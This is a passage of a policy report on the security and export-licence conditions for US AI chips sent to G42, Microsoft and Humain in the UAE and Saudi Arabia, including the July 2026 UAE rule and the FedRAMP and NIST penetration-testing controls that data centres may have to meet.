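Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so these terms remain unconfirmed. The wording reported by Axios also leaves some doubt about whether "access" includes logging in over the internet. BIS probably meant to include it, because a ban on people who are physically in China would achieve little if it covered only physical entry to a building in the UAE.

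The last term concerns training, and Axios did not report a similar ban on running finished models for Chinese customers. The difference matters because Microsoft planned to use its Emirati data centres mainly to run models. The restriction on access may, however, have the same effect as a ban.

Documents that G42 showed the CSIS researchers in late 2024 list further US licence requirements: limits on dealing with Entity List companies, "conformity inspections", notifying BIS of noncompliance, keeping records and monitoring computer security. The list gives only headings, and it is unclear who carries out the inspections or what they check. G42 separately listed measures that it said it had added itself, including more than 100 security controls from the NIST 800-53 catalogue and stricter customer checks, particularly for customers training the most advanced models.

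G42 was, by its own account, doing more than its 2024 licence required. It was asking for more chips at the time, so it had an interest in presenting itself this way. One of its executives also complained to the researchers that compliance had made its prices too high and was driving customers to competitors. The executive asked Washington to apply the same requirements to companies worldwide.

### The May 2025 framework and the approvals for American companies

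Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports that the two governments signed the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership during President Trump's visit in May 2025. American officials set out plans to ship hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* cites people familiar with the US agreements with the two countries, who said the agreements include terms to prevent the diversion of sensitive technology to foreign adversaries.

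The partnership did not replace export licences, and approvals came slowly, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports. Smith said Microsoft was about to run out of computing capacity in the UAE when its licences arrived, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025).

Microsoft received these licences in September 2025. It measures the computing power they allow in A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. Its earlier licences had allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE. The new ones allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more, using much faster GB300 chips, which almost quadrupled Microsoft's permitted computing power there.

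Microsoft said the earlier licences required it to meet strong cybersecurity and national security conditions, and that the September licences were based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards". Smith called the conditions "very strict". Because Microsoft had to comply with the security conditions, its statements are good evidence that BIS imposed them and revised them in 2025. But Microsoft did not describe the revisions, and "strict" is the company's own judgement.

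Oracle also received approval that autumn, but Emirati companies did not. In October, a G42 spokesperson told Semafor that the company had built its security system "to meet and exceed license conditions" (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). Semafor noted that G42 had few improvements left to offer because its procedures already met industry standards.

The negotiations covered investment as well as security, and the approvals for American companies followed an Emirati promise of matching investments in the United States. BIS may also have found it easier to start with companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, which do most of their business in the United States and so have more to lose from breaking a condition.

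### The approvals of 19 November 2025

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and Humain themselves. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approvals are conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It adds that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and will monitor compliance continuously. The present tense suggests that BIS and the companies were still working out some details at the time.

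Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. Going by Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit calculations, a GB300 is about eight times as fast as an A100. Each approval therefore covered computing power equivalent to roughly 280,000 A100s, more than four times what Microsoft had received in September.

Less is publicly known about the conditions of these approvals than about those of Microsoft's 2024 licence, despite the size of the approvals. Hawkins's sources declined to describe the security conditions. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called the requirements a "vague mandate" and urged the Commerce Department to publish them, so that chipmakers and data-centre operators would know what requirements to build to.

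Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, objected in the committee Democrats' *Trump Administration’s Decision to Authorize AI-Chip Exports to Saudi Arabia and UAE* (2025) that the administration had approved the chips "without guardrails or meaningful concessions". His objection is hard to reconcile with the department's statement that conditions exist, but the department has given the public no way to judge whether they are rigorous.

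The law firm Morgan Lewis argues that the Trump administration has in practice applied many of the AI Diffusion Rule's security and customer-check requirements through individual deals. It infers this from the Commerce Department's announcement about the Gulf and the January 2026 rule on chips for China. The China rule does require customer checks, but neither source shows whether G42 or Humain must meet a security standard as demanding as the Diffusion Rule's.

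The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced in May 2026 that the first shipments of Nvidia chips had arrived in the UAE, according to The National. He presumably meant the first under the new arrangements, since Microsoft and G42 had both received Nvidia chips earlier. The deliveries came about six months after the approvals. It is unclear how many chips arrived or whether the security conditions caused any of the delay.

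### Humain's guarantees and deliveries

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in October 2025 that the company had given American officials detailed guarantees. One was a promise not to buy equipment from Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). After the November approval, Profit by Pakistan Today's *US clears $1 billion Nvidia chip sales to Gulf state–backed AI firms* (2025) reported that the safeguards agreed with Saudi Arabia had not been disclosed.

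It is reasonable to infer that the promise about Huawei became a condition of Humain's approval, but neither the company nor the Commerce Department has confirmed it. The promise covers only one manufacturer, does not address who may rent Humain's chips, and does not bind other Saudi companies. CSIS noted in early 2025 that Saudi Arabia was expanding joint ventures with Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba and SenseTime, and had recently invested $400 million in the Chinese AI company Zhipu.

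Humain received chips sooner than the UAE did under the new approvals. Around the end of 2025, Amin announced on LinkedIn that its first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reported in February 2026 that the California video company Luma AI planned to start using Saudi computing power within weeks. Humain already has foreign customers to check, since by the end of August systems with AMD's MI355X chips were also running in Saudi Arabia and serving its customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

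In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 more chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain is to install about 6,000 of them from the fourth quarter of 2026, for customers that include AI companies, businesses and government bodies. The other 21,000, of Nvidia's next generation, are due from mid-2027 if the companies reach final agreements, and most of those are for an unnamed American client.

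Humain still depends on US approval for its chips. It is not public whether the November 2025 approval covers the new orders, how much of it the company has used or whether BIS has issued further licences. Humain has said it wants up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years. The 35,000 approved in November 2025 are less than 6% of that, so BIS should have many chances to revise the conditions.

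### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 has disclosed more about its security than Humain has. G42 (2025) said in a press release on 20 November that its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE) would govern the newly approved chips. The RTE is the security and compliance system in which G42 runs controlled American technology. Talal Al Kaissi, who heads G42's cloud business Core42, told an audience in July 2026 that the RTE grew out of the assurance agreement and that the US government and Microsoft had heavily influenced its design.

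G42 set out the main elements in February 2026:

- **Access controls.** These cover both the buildings and the computer systems. Al Kaissi linked the physical side to the risk of diversion and the other side to the risk of improper logins.
- **Staff screening.** G42 checks its personnel and requires authorisation before they can work with the systems.
- **Logging.** G42 monitors the systems continuously and records activity.
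- **Separation.** G42 uses what it calls "segregation mechanisms" to keep the use of the chips controlled and compliant. It did not specify whether this means separating customers, networks or both.

G42 said that the controls follow the principles of SP 800-53, the catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on which FedRAMP also draws. The catalogue has sections corresponding to each of G42's four elements. For example, control PS-3 requires an organisation to screen people before giving them access to a system, and to screen them again under conditions and at a frequency that the organisation sets. Two data centres can therefore both comply with PS-3 even if one vets its staff much more often than the other.

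In its 2024 documents, G42 mentions more than 100 controls, while FedRAMP High has about 410, including enhancements to basic controls. G42 may count differently and may have added many since. But claiming to follow the catalogue's "principles" is weaker than claiming to meet its High baseline, and G42 has not named an outside assessor who has certified the RTE.

G42 also said in its November 2025 press release that the RTE was "approved under" the guidelines of the Commerce Department and BIS. It did not identify the guidelines, and the Commerce Department did not mention the RTE in its statement on the approvals. The department is unlikely to have allowed the sale if it thought the RTE inadequate, but allowing the sale does not mean that BIS has tested the RTE or approved each part of it.

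US officials have publicly praised G42's work. Al Kaissi said the State Department had called the RTE a "gold standard". In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, told a House committee that G42's plan to track the location and use of its chips could become a model (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). Helberg described this as a pilot "on a voluntary basis", so the tracking is probably not a licence condition.

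CSIS researchers provide the best independent account, although they visited a year before the November 2025 approvals. They toured a 21-megawatt site and found it plausible that the controls were in place, but could not fully verify G42's claims. The Emirati government paid for some of the delegation's travel and accommodation, but not for the research or writing.

Semafor reported in 2024, citing people familiar with G42's data centres, that G42 physically separated the computing equipment from systems such as cooling and security cameras, so that an intruder could not use a weakness in a camera to reach the servers. G42 also barred Chinese nationals from working at the sites and monitored computing use for sudden changes that might reveal a customer training a very large model. The encryption met FIPS 140-2, a general US government standard with four levels of protection. Semafor calls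 it "military-level" but did not report which level G42 uses.

Outsiders have therefore seen security measures at one site and heard about others. No independent assessment of how well the RTE works is public, so the evidence is largely G42's own statements and whatever BIS has learned in private. Al Kaissi said in July 2026 that G42 would keep the RTE, even though a new rule that month had removed G42's need for chip licences.

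### Do any of the licences require test attacks or KYC audits?

No known public account of a Gulf licence lists a penetration test, a red-team exercise or a know-your-customer (KYC) audit as a condition. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined system or building. A red-team exercise is a broader attack that also tests whether the defenders notice and respond. A KYC audit is an independent review of a company's customer checks.

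In 2024, Semafor reported that G42 had hired US Defense Department contractors to "red team" its data centres and look for ways in. Semafor presented this as G42's own choice. CSIS also mentions the contractors but relies on Semafor, so there is only one source for the exercise. The contractors' findings are not public.

The public evidence for KYC audits is weaker still. Microsoft said it had based its compliance work under the assurance agreement on industry best practices and "auditing standards". The agreement covers customer checks, so the companies may well audit them. But Microsoft did not mention an independent auditor or attribute the requirement to a licence.

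BIS could still have required penetration tests without naming them, by requiring data centres to meet NIST's High baseline, which includes them under control CA-8. Whether any Gulf licence requires that baseline is unknown.

| Duty | Company | Evidence that a licence requires it |
|---|---|---|
| No access for people from arms-embargoed countries or staff of Chinese organisations; no model training for people from those countries | Microsoft, 2024 | Reported: unnamed sources quoted by Axios |
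| Entity List limits, conformity inspections, notifying BIS of noncompliance, record-keeping, security monitoring | G42, 2024 | Company: G42 documents seen by CSIS |
| Cybersecurity and national security conditions | Microsoft, 2024 and 2025 | Company: Microsoft, without details |
| "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" | G42 and Humain, 2025 | Official: Commerce Department, without details |
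| Running the chips inside the RTE | G42, 2025 | Inferred: G42 says that the RTE governs the chips |
| No purchases from Huawei | Humain, 2025 | Inferred: Humain says that it gave US officials this guarantee |
| KYC checks | G42 and Humain, 2025 | Inferred: lawyers' reading of other US rules and statements |
| Red-team exercises | G42, 2024 | None: Semafor reports them as G42's own measure |
| Penetration tests and KYC audits | All three | None |

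## What binds Emirati buyers that no longer need a licence?

Since 10 July 2026, exporters have been able to send advanced AI chips to the Emirati government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies in the UAE without a licence. BIS can attach licence conditions only to a licence, so these buyers are now subject mainly to general export-control law, their own promises and the risk of losing their approval. The approval for G42 and Core42 is due to lapse on 6 April 2027.

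### What the July 2026 rule changed

The Federal Register rule removed the UAE from Country Group D:4 and from D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons, and added it to A:5. That change alone would have let almost any buyer in the UAE get advanced chips without a licence, so BIS kept the licence requirement specifically for the UAE. An exporter can ship without a licence only if the "ultimate consignee" (the main recipient abroad) and all end users are on BIS's list of approved entities in Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the EAR.

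The list also controls access to Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception for many military, space and dual-use goods.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips | STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | Does not cover state-owned corporations, or the agencies' contractors and grantees |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | No licence needed | No | Approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
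| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX | Licence needed | No | BIS "intends to favorably review" applications for chips and servers |
| Other companies | Licence needed | No | May apply to join the list |

BIS gave the American companies STA so that they could import equipment for their data centres, such as thermal imaging cameras for security.

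The promise to MGX appears in BIS's explanation of the rule, not in the regulation itself. Morgan Lewis therefore advises exporters that MGX's purchases are likely to receive favourable review but still need a licence. BIS can attach conditions to each of those licences, which gives it more direct control over MGX than over G42.

Approval of an American company extends to its subsidiaries, but the entries for the Emirati companies contain no such extension. Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds data centres, is not on the list, so an exporter would be taking a risk by assuming that G42's approval covers it.

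Other companies can apply by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Defense and Energy Departments, which helped assess data centres under the 2024 programme for validated end users. BIS says it will consider an applicant's compliance capabilities and track record, but Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify what information to submit. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process "undefined". The 2024 programme required a customer list, a security plan and consent to on-site reviews.

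The law firm Covington noticed that BIS had amended the paragraph on the less powerful class of chips, 3A090.b, to name the UAE and exempt approved entities, but had not amended the paragraph on the most powerful chips. That paragraph still contained the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, so G42's exemption for those chips depended on BIS's explanation and the wording of the list. BIS seems to have closed this gap in November 2026, when it rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight report that the new rule requires a licence for the UAE but exempts transactions that involve only pre-approved entities.

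### What happens to the old licence conditions

New shipments to an approved entity carry no conditions from a licence or a licence exception. Covington explains that approved entities receive chips without either, whereas a company that uses licence exception STA has to meet detailed requirements on certification, notification and record-keeping. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) sets no security standard for G42 or Core42 and does not require them to check customers, file reports or accept inspections.

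The conditions on chips that G42 and Microsoft received under earlier licences probably ended on 10 July 2026, including the duties to report to BIS and the limits on who could enter Microsoft's data centre. Under BIS's § 750.7, licence conditions end once goods "can be exported or reexported without a license", as these chips now can for both companies.

BIS has interpreted the provision broadly before. Its *SNAP-R FAQs* says that when an item no longer needs a licence, a validated end user's conditions no longer apply to shipments or to its "ongoing use" of the item. That guidance deals with a different programme, and with changes to the list of controlled goods, whereas the July rule exempts particular recipients. It is still the best available evidence of how BIS would treat chips already in use.

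Some conditions may have survived. If the chips also have an end user that is not an approved entity, a new shipment for that use would still need a licence, so the release might not apply. The provision also does not cover what happens if G42 loses its approval in 2027. BIS might argue that the old conditions apply again, while G42 could reply that it is "no longer bound" by them. The wording of the licences could affect the answer, but the licences are confidential.

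Companies have an incentive to stop using licences. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to assess promptly whether they can restructure licensed shipments and pending applications to use a licence exception. Conditions on chips for approved entities will therefore probably become rarer, even where the law leaves some in place.

### The general bans that still apply

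BIS says in the July rule that approval does not override the licence requirements in part 744 of the EAR, which depend on who will use an item and for what. According to Covington, these requirements include the ownership test for companies linked to D:5 countries or Macau, and the restriction on training AI models for such companies when the models are intended for use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The July rule, however, lifted some missile-related restrictions in part 744 for the UAE.

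Morgan Lewis adds that the bans on conspiracy, evasion and helping others break the rules still apply, as does General Prohibition 10 on goods involved in a known violation. These bans cover G42 as well as its suppliers.

The November 2026 rule on remote access is also in part 744, so it applies to approved entities. According to the National Law Review, the rule requires an exporter that ships chips without a licence to tell the recipient that it will need BIS's permission if it later provides the restricted kind of remote access. The exporter must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. This duty to inform is the nearest equivalent to a licence condition for these shipments.

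These bans prohibit certain users and uses, but they do not require the guards, staff vetting, test attacks or regular reports that the old licence conditions did. If G42 stopped screening its employees, it would not break part 744 unless a barred user or use was involved. A licence condition on staff screening would have let BIS act before any harm occurred.

### Whether cloud customers count as end users

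The requirement that all end users be approved could be very strict or fairly loose, depending on whether it covers cloud customers. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) warns exporters to check every end user, not just the purchaser. That is simple if Microsoft uses the chips for its own models, but much harder if Core42 rents them to hundreds of customers who never possess a chip.

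Suppose Core42 rents computing time to a private bank in Abu Dhabi. If the bank is an end user, the exporter needs a licence unless the bank is on the approved list. If Core42 is the only end user, the exporter can ship without a licence and the bank faces only the bans in part 744.

The July rule refers to the general definition of an end user in § 748.5 of the EAR, which covers the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item. A cloud customer uses the chips in one sense but does not receive them, which supports the looser reading. BIS's past advice that the EAR did not cover computing services also supports it. So does the choice of approved entities, because Core42, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle all rent out computing power, and licence-free access would be of little use to their cloud businesses if every customer needed approval.

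BIS has since made the stricter reading more plausible. Holland & Knight report that, in the November rule, BIS described a customer that takes more than half of a data centre's computing power as the centre's primary "remote end user". BIS was interpreting a different provision, on companies linked to China and other D:5 countries, and may not have adopted the same meaning for the approved list. Still, an exporter supplying a data centre that has one dominant, unapproved customer would have good reason to ask BIS.

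The limits on government approval raise a similar problem. The Emirati armed forces can receive chips without a licence, but their contractors are not approved, so a contractor that runs the system for them could count as an unapproved end user.

### What G42 and the two governments have promised

The Emirati government has also made commitments to Washington. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology" as a reason for the new status, but does not describe any specific duties. In August 2026, two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, wrote to the Commerce Department asking for the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls or diversion (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

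An agreement between governments would give Washington diplomatic leverage, but a company that acted against it would not automatically violate the EAR. The separate assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42 presumably remains in force, since nothing published suggests it depended on a licence.

G42 has promised to keep its security system, the RTE. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, thinks the new rule will improve security. In November, G42 told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that it would "continue to operate in full compliance with all applicable requirements", which commits it only to what the law already requires. Its earlier promise to keep the RTE goes further, but BIS could not penalise G42 merely for breaking it.

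G42 nevertheless has a strong reason to keep its word until at least April 2027. BIS will judge any application for renewed approval partly on the company's track record. BIS can also change the list quickly, since the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual requirement for public notice and comment. G42 could therefore lose its supply of chips if it dropped the safeguards.

This incentive works only if BIS finds out what G42 is doing. BIS has an Export Control Officer in the UAE, but the July rule does not require G42 to report anything. G42's voluntary tracking pilot may help. Combs reported that Helberg said it would give American officials a "common operating picture" to show that nobody was accessing the chips improperly. Officials might learn more from the pilot than from occasional reports, but G42 could end it.

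### The April 2027 deadline

Under the regulation, the approval of G42 and Core42 "shall automatically expire on April 6, 2027", 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Egan and colleagues give 10 April, which is 270 days after BIS published the rule on 14 July. Morgan Lewis places the expiry 270 days after 6 April, apparently by mistake.

BIS's explanation of the rule says that, to keep their status, the companies can also "become U.S. companies" by the deadline or apply for approval through the advisory opinion process. The regulation itself mentions only a notice from BIS. Read literally, it would end G42's approval unless BIS had issued a notice, even if G42 had become an American company. BIS would probably issue one in that case, but G42 would be unwise to rely on this without written confirmation.

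Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define what it means to become a US company. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a requirement and did not know how seriously to take it. Registering a company in an American state might be enough. BIS might instead expect G42 to sell a majority stake to American investors, or put its most sensitive businesses under American control with a separate board.

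G42 appears to be considering a sale. The Jerusalem Post, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Emirati officials had indicated that G42 planned to become a US company owned mainly by American investors. According to EnterpriseAM, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. In its November statement, G42 pointed to its American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, and declined to comment on specific plans. As of early December 2026, neither G42 nor BIS had announced a change of ownership or an extension.

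Becoming American could damage part of G42's business. It sells "sovereign AI" to governments and important industries in the Middle East and Africa, promising them legal and political control over their data and computing. American law-enforcement agencies with a warrant can demand data that US companies store anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American status would "fatally compromise" G42's sovereign AI offer.

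EnterpriseAM suggests that the administration may have set the deadline because it wants a chance to reconsider if American technology reaches China, leverage in its wider economic relationship with the UAE, or an ownership stake like the one it took in Intel. The first two reasons explain why the approval is temporary but not why BIS asked the companies to become American. Wanting a stake explains that request better, although the rule does not mention one.

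If the approval lapses, exporters will again need licences to send new chips to G42, and BIS will be able to attach conditions to those licences. G42 might also be able to use what remains of the November 2025 approvals, since licences normally last four years. A sale could complicate this, because BIS's rules call for a new licence application after a material change, such as new ownership of a company named in the licence.

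The Emirati side also has leverage. Microsoft and Silver Lake would benefit if G42 kept its access, and Emirati investors hold stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. BIS may therefore extend the approval without insisting on a change of ownership.

### The other Gulf states still need licences

The UAE is the first Arab country in Country Group A:5, according to Ata's *Major US boost for UAE* (2026). Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states have received no comparable exemption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rule kept the chip licence requirement for countries in Country Group D:4, which includes Saudi Arabia.

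Humain's licence conditions therefore remain in force, while much of G42's security work is now voluntary. The difference also affects American companies, since Microsoft can receive chips without a licence in Abu Dhabi but not in Riyadh.

Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to become the template if Washington grants similar treatment to other Gulf states. It also thinks the security measures Emirati companies developed under earlier licences will shape what American officials expect of others in the region. If both predictions are right, Saudi companies may first have to build expensive safeguards and later be free to drop them.

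### The dispute over the UAE's access

The Trump administration justifies the rule mainly by the UAE's value as an ally. BIS cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US military campaign against Iran. According to The Jerusalem Post's account of the *Wall Street Journal* report, Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials had sought chips for years and approached the White House again after the war began. They pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major defence partner in 2016.

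Supporters also cite investment. BIS says the UAE has reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States overall. These are economic benefits, but they do not make the chips in Abu Dhabi more secure.

Another argument for easier access is that it keeps Chinese suppliers out. Combs reports that Microsoft and Nvidia opposed the Biden administration's stricter rules, arguing that the rules would push allies towards Chinese technology. The argument is stronger for older or less demanding uses than for training leading models, where Nvidia has had no close rival. Licensing had already helped persuade G42 to scrap its Huawei equipment. The July rule does not require G42 to keep Chinese equipment out.

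Critics doubt that the UAE can prevent diversion. In an August letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the UAE is the only country in A:5 that belongs to none of the international export-control groups. She called it a leading transshipment hub for illegal trade with China and the Middle East. She also cited a *Politico* report that the administration had overruled career Commerce Department staff who warned against the change.

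BIS replies that the UAE has become a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and works closely with American officials. Greenberg Traurig, which advises companies that want to use the new rule, still sees "significant risks" of evasion in the UAE. Warren's point about the export-control groups applies most directly to the military and dual-use goods that the UAE can now receive under STA. BIS kept the licence requirement for chips sent to most Emirati companies, so an unknown trading firm in Dubai gained no new access to them. For chips, the rule's main drawback is that BIS gave up its conditions on the largest buyers.

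G42's past ties to China make that drawback more serious. Middle East Eye, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei and helped to extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. The report relies on unnamed sources and describes events before G42 said it had sold its Chinese holdings. Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about dealings with China. Even if he is right, G42's history is a reason for regular checks that do not depend on the company's cooperation.

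Some critics object to building the data centres in the Gulf. The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump’s Gulf AI Deals* argues that American companies could build large data centres in more reliable allied countries. Just Security reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain again in summer 2026, but it still sees a case for cooperation because the Gulf has cheap energy and its governments want to invest. Licence conditions can't protect data centres from missiles, but requiring a licence for each large sale would let BIS reconsider how many chips to allow within range.

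The most political objection concerns President Trump's family business. Days before his inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's sons had co-founded. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks cite press reports that the Trump family received about $187 million from the deal. According to Warren, Sheikh Tahnoon also controls MGX. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance.

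Warren called the July decision a "corrupt deal" in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). She had already asked the Senate in February 2026 to condemn the earlier chip sales to the UAE and call for their reversal, according to the committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026). The White House responded that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that there are "no conflicts of interest", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty Financial or the president's family. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks say he did not answer the same question about Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

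The White House's answer is weak because a trust run by the president's children does not remove the family's financial interest. But that interest does not prove that the payments caused the decision. The Biden administration had also approved chips for G42, and the UAE's help in the war gave the White House another motive. The promise to MGX is harder to explain, because BIS gave reasons for improving the UAE's status as a whole but none for singling out MGX.

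## How is a data centre's security tested before the chips go into service?

No published rule now in force requires a Gulf data centre to pass a test attack before it starts running American chips, and no public account of a licence mentions such a test. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, came closest to requiring one. Its tests came from FedRAMP, so FedRAMP's documents are the best public guide to what a confidential licence might require.

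### Penetration tests, red-team exercises and AI red-teaming

A penetration test has a defined target, such as a login system or a server hall. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue FedRAMP draws on, distinguishes it from automated scanning. A scanner looks for known flaws, while skilled testers also check whether an attacker could exploit them.

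In a red-team exercise, the attackers have a goal, such as reaching a protected file, and can combine several approaches, including deceiving staff. The exercise also tests the defenders, so the operator usually warns only a few of them. A penetration test might find an unlocked side door, while a red-team exercise might also show that the guards took two hours to notice someone using it.

Red-teaming an AI model is different from red-teaming a data centre. Testers give the model questions and tasks to see whether it behaves dangerously, for example by helping someone make a weapon. They don't test the security of the building or network where the model runs.

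BIS has required penetration tests and red-team exercises only indirectly, by citing NIST and FedRAMP standards that include them. None of its published data-centre rules requires tests of whether a model gives dangerous answers. The closest provision, in the Diffusion Rule, directed operators to follow a National Security Agency guide on deploying AI systems securely. That guide recommends adversarial testing of models, but the purpose is to see whether attackers could compromise them.

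### The NIST control behind the tests

Control CA-8 in the NIST catalogue requires an organisation to carry out penetration tests, but lets it decide how often and on which systems. NIST also offers three additions, which it calls enhancements:

- **CA-8(1), independent testers.** The testers must have no conflict of interest over the development, operation or management of the system.
- **CA-8(2), red-team exercises.** NIST notes that penetration tests may take place mainly in a laboratory, while red-team exercises can better reflect real conditions.
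- **CA-8(3), tests of the building.** The organisation chooses how often testers try to get in and whether to announce the attempts.

FedRAMP's highest level includes CA-8, CA-8(1) and CA-8(2) but not CA-8(3), which covers attempts to get past a facility's physical access controls, according to FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA)*. Assessors review physical access every year under another control, but that is different from trying to get past it.

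Paragraph 14 of the security guidelines in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, required data centres to be "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High" and to meet control CA-8(3), which adds physical tests of the building. An operator would therefore have needed these tests as well as independent penetration tests and red-team exercises. The same sentence of the guidelines lists PE-3(3), which requires guards at the entrances around the clock, so the physical tests would have covered the guards as well as the doors.

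BIS did not specify how often testers had to try to enter the building, or whether the attempts had to be unannounced. An operator might have complied by arranging one announced attempt every few years, if its assessor accepted that. The assessor's yearly attestation would not necessarily have meant that anyone had tested the building that year.

### What FedRAMP changed in 2026

Any licence that refers to "FedRAMP High" uses a name that FedRAMP has dropped. Under rules that took effect on 4 July 2026, FedRAMP certifies cloud services in four classes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that Classes B, C and D were formerly Low, Moderate and High. Class A is a new, transitional class for providers working towards a higher one. The outside assessors, termed "third-party assessment organizations" in the Diffusion Rule, are now "independent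 assessors".

The new classes are not exact replacements for the old levels. According to *FedRAMP Controls*, by the American consultancy Elevate, a class indicates how much assurance a provider gives about its security, and FedRAMP warns agencies not to treat Class D as simply another name for High. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, FedRAMP has removed most of the values it used to set within NIST's controls and expects providers to choose their own.

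FedRAMP previously required a penetration test at least every 12 months, unless officials approved a different interval. The control now lets the provider choose the interval. However, FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires Class D providers to have an outside assessment every year that includes independent penetration testing and red-team exercises. If a licence mentions only "FedRAMP High", the operator would be wise to ask BIS which version applies.

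A new Gulf operator could also struggle to get a FedRAMP certificate. FedRAMP is replacing its older certification route, Rev5, with one called 20x, and will accept no new Rev5 certifications after 11 June 2027. A preview that FedRAMP published in May 2026 excluded providers from 20x if they run their own infrastructure or want Class D. An operator of a large Gulf data centre would probably fall into both groups. BIS could avoid the problem by requiring an accredited assessor to attest to the controls, but not a FedRAMP certificate, as it did in the Diffusion Rule.

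### How a test proceeds

FedRAMP's (2022) penetration-test guidance for cloud providers, which predates the new rules, is the most detailed official account of the process. Elevate's *FedRAMP Penetration Testing* explains that providers now choose the scope based on risk instead of following a fixed list of attack routes. The older list is still useful for deciding what to test.

#### Scope and authority

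The operator and the testers first agree which systems and buildings will be tested. The testers should have documented permission before testing anything. Getting it takes some work in the Gulf, where one company may own the building, another the chips and a third the network connection. FedRAMP makes the cloud provider responsible for getting permission from all of them.

A cloud service that runs on another FedRAMP-authorised service does not normally have to test that underlying service again. A Gulf operator may still have to test its building and underlying servers, because its suppliers may never have gone through a FedRAMP assessment.

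Elevate, which says it has experience of more than 500 penetration tests, warns that some providers exclude from the test the parts attackers are most likely to target, and so get a clean report that "means nothing". Elevate sells help with preparing for these tests, but its warning is consistent with FedRAMP's requirement that testers justify any attack route they omit.

#### Rules of engagement

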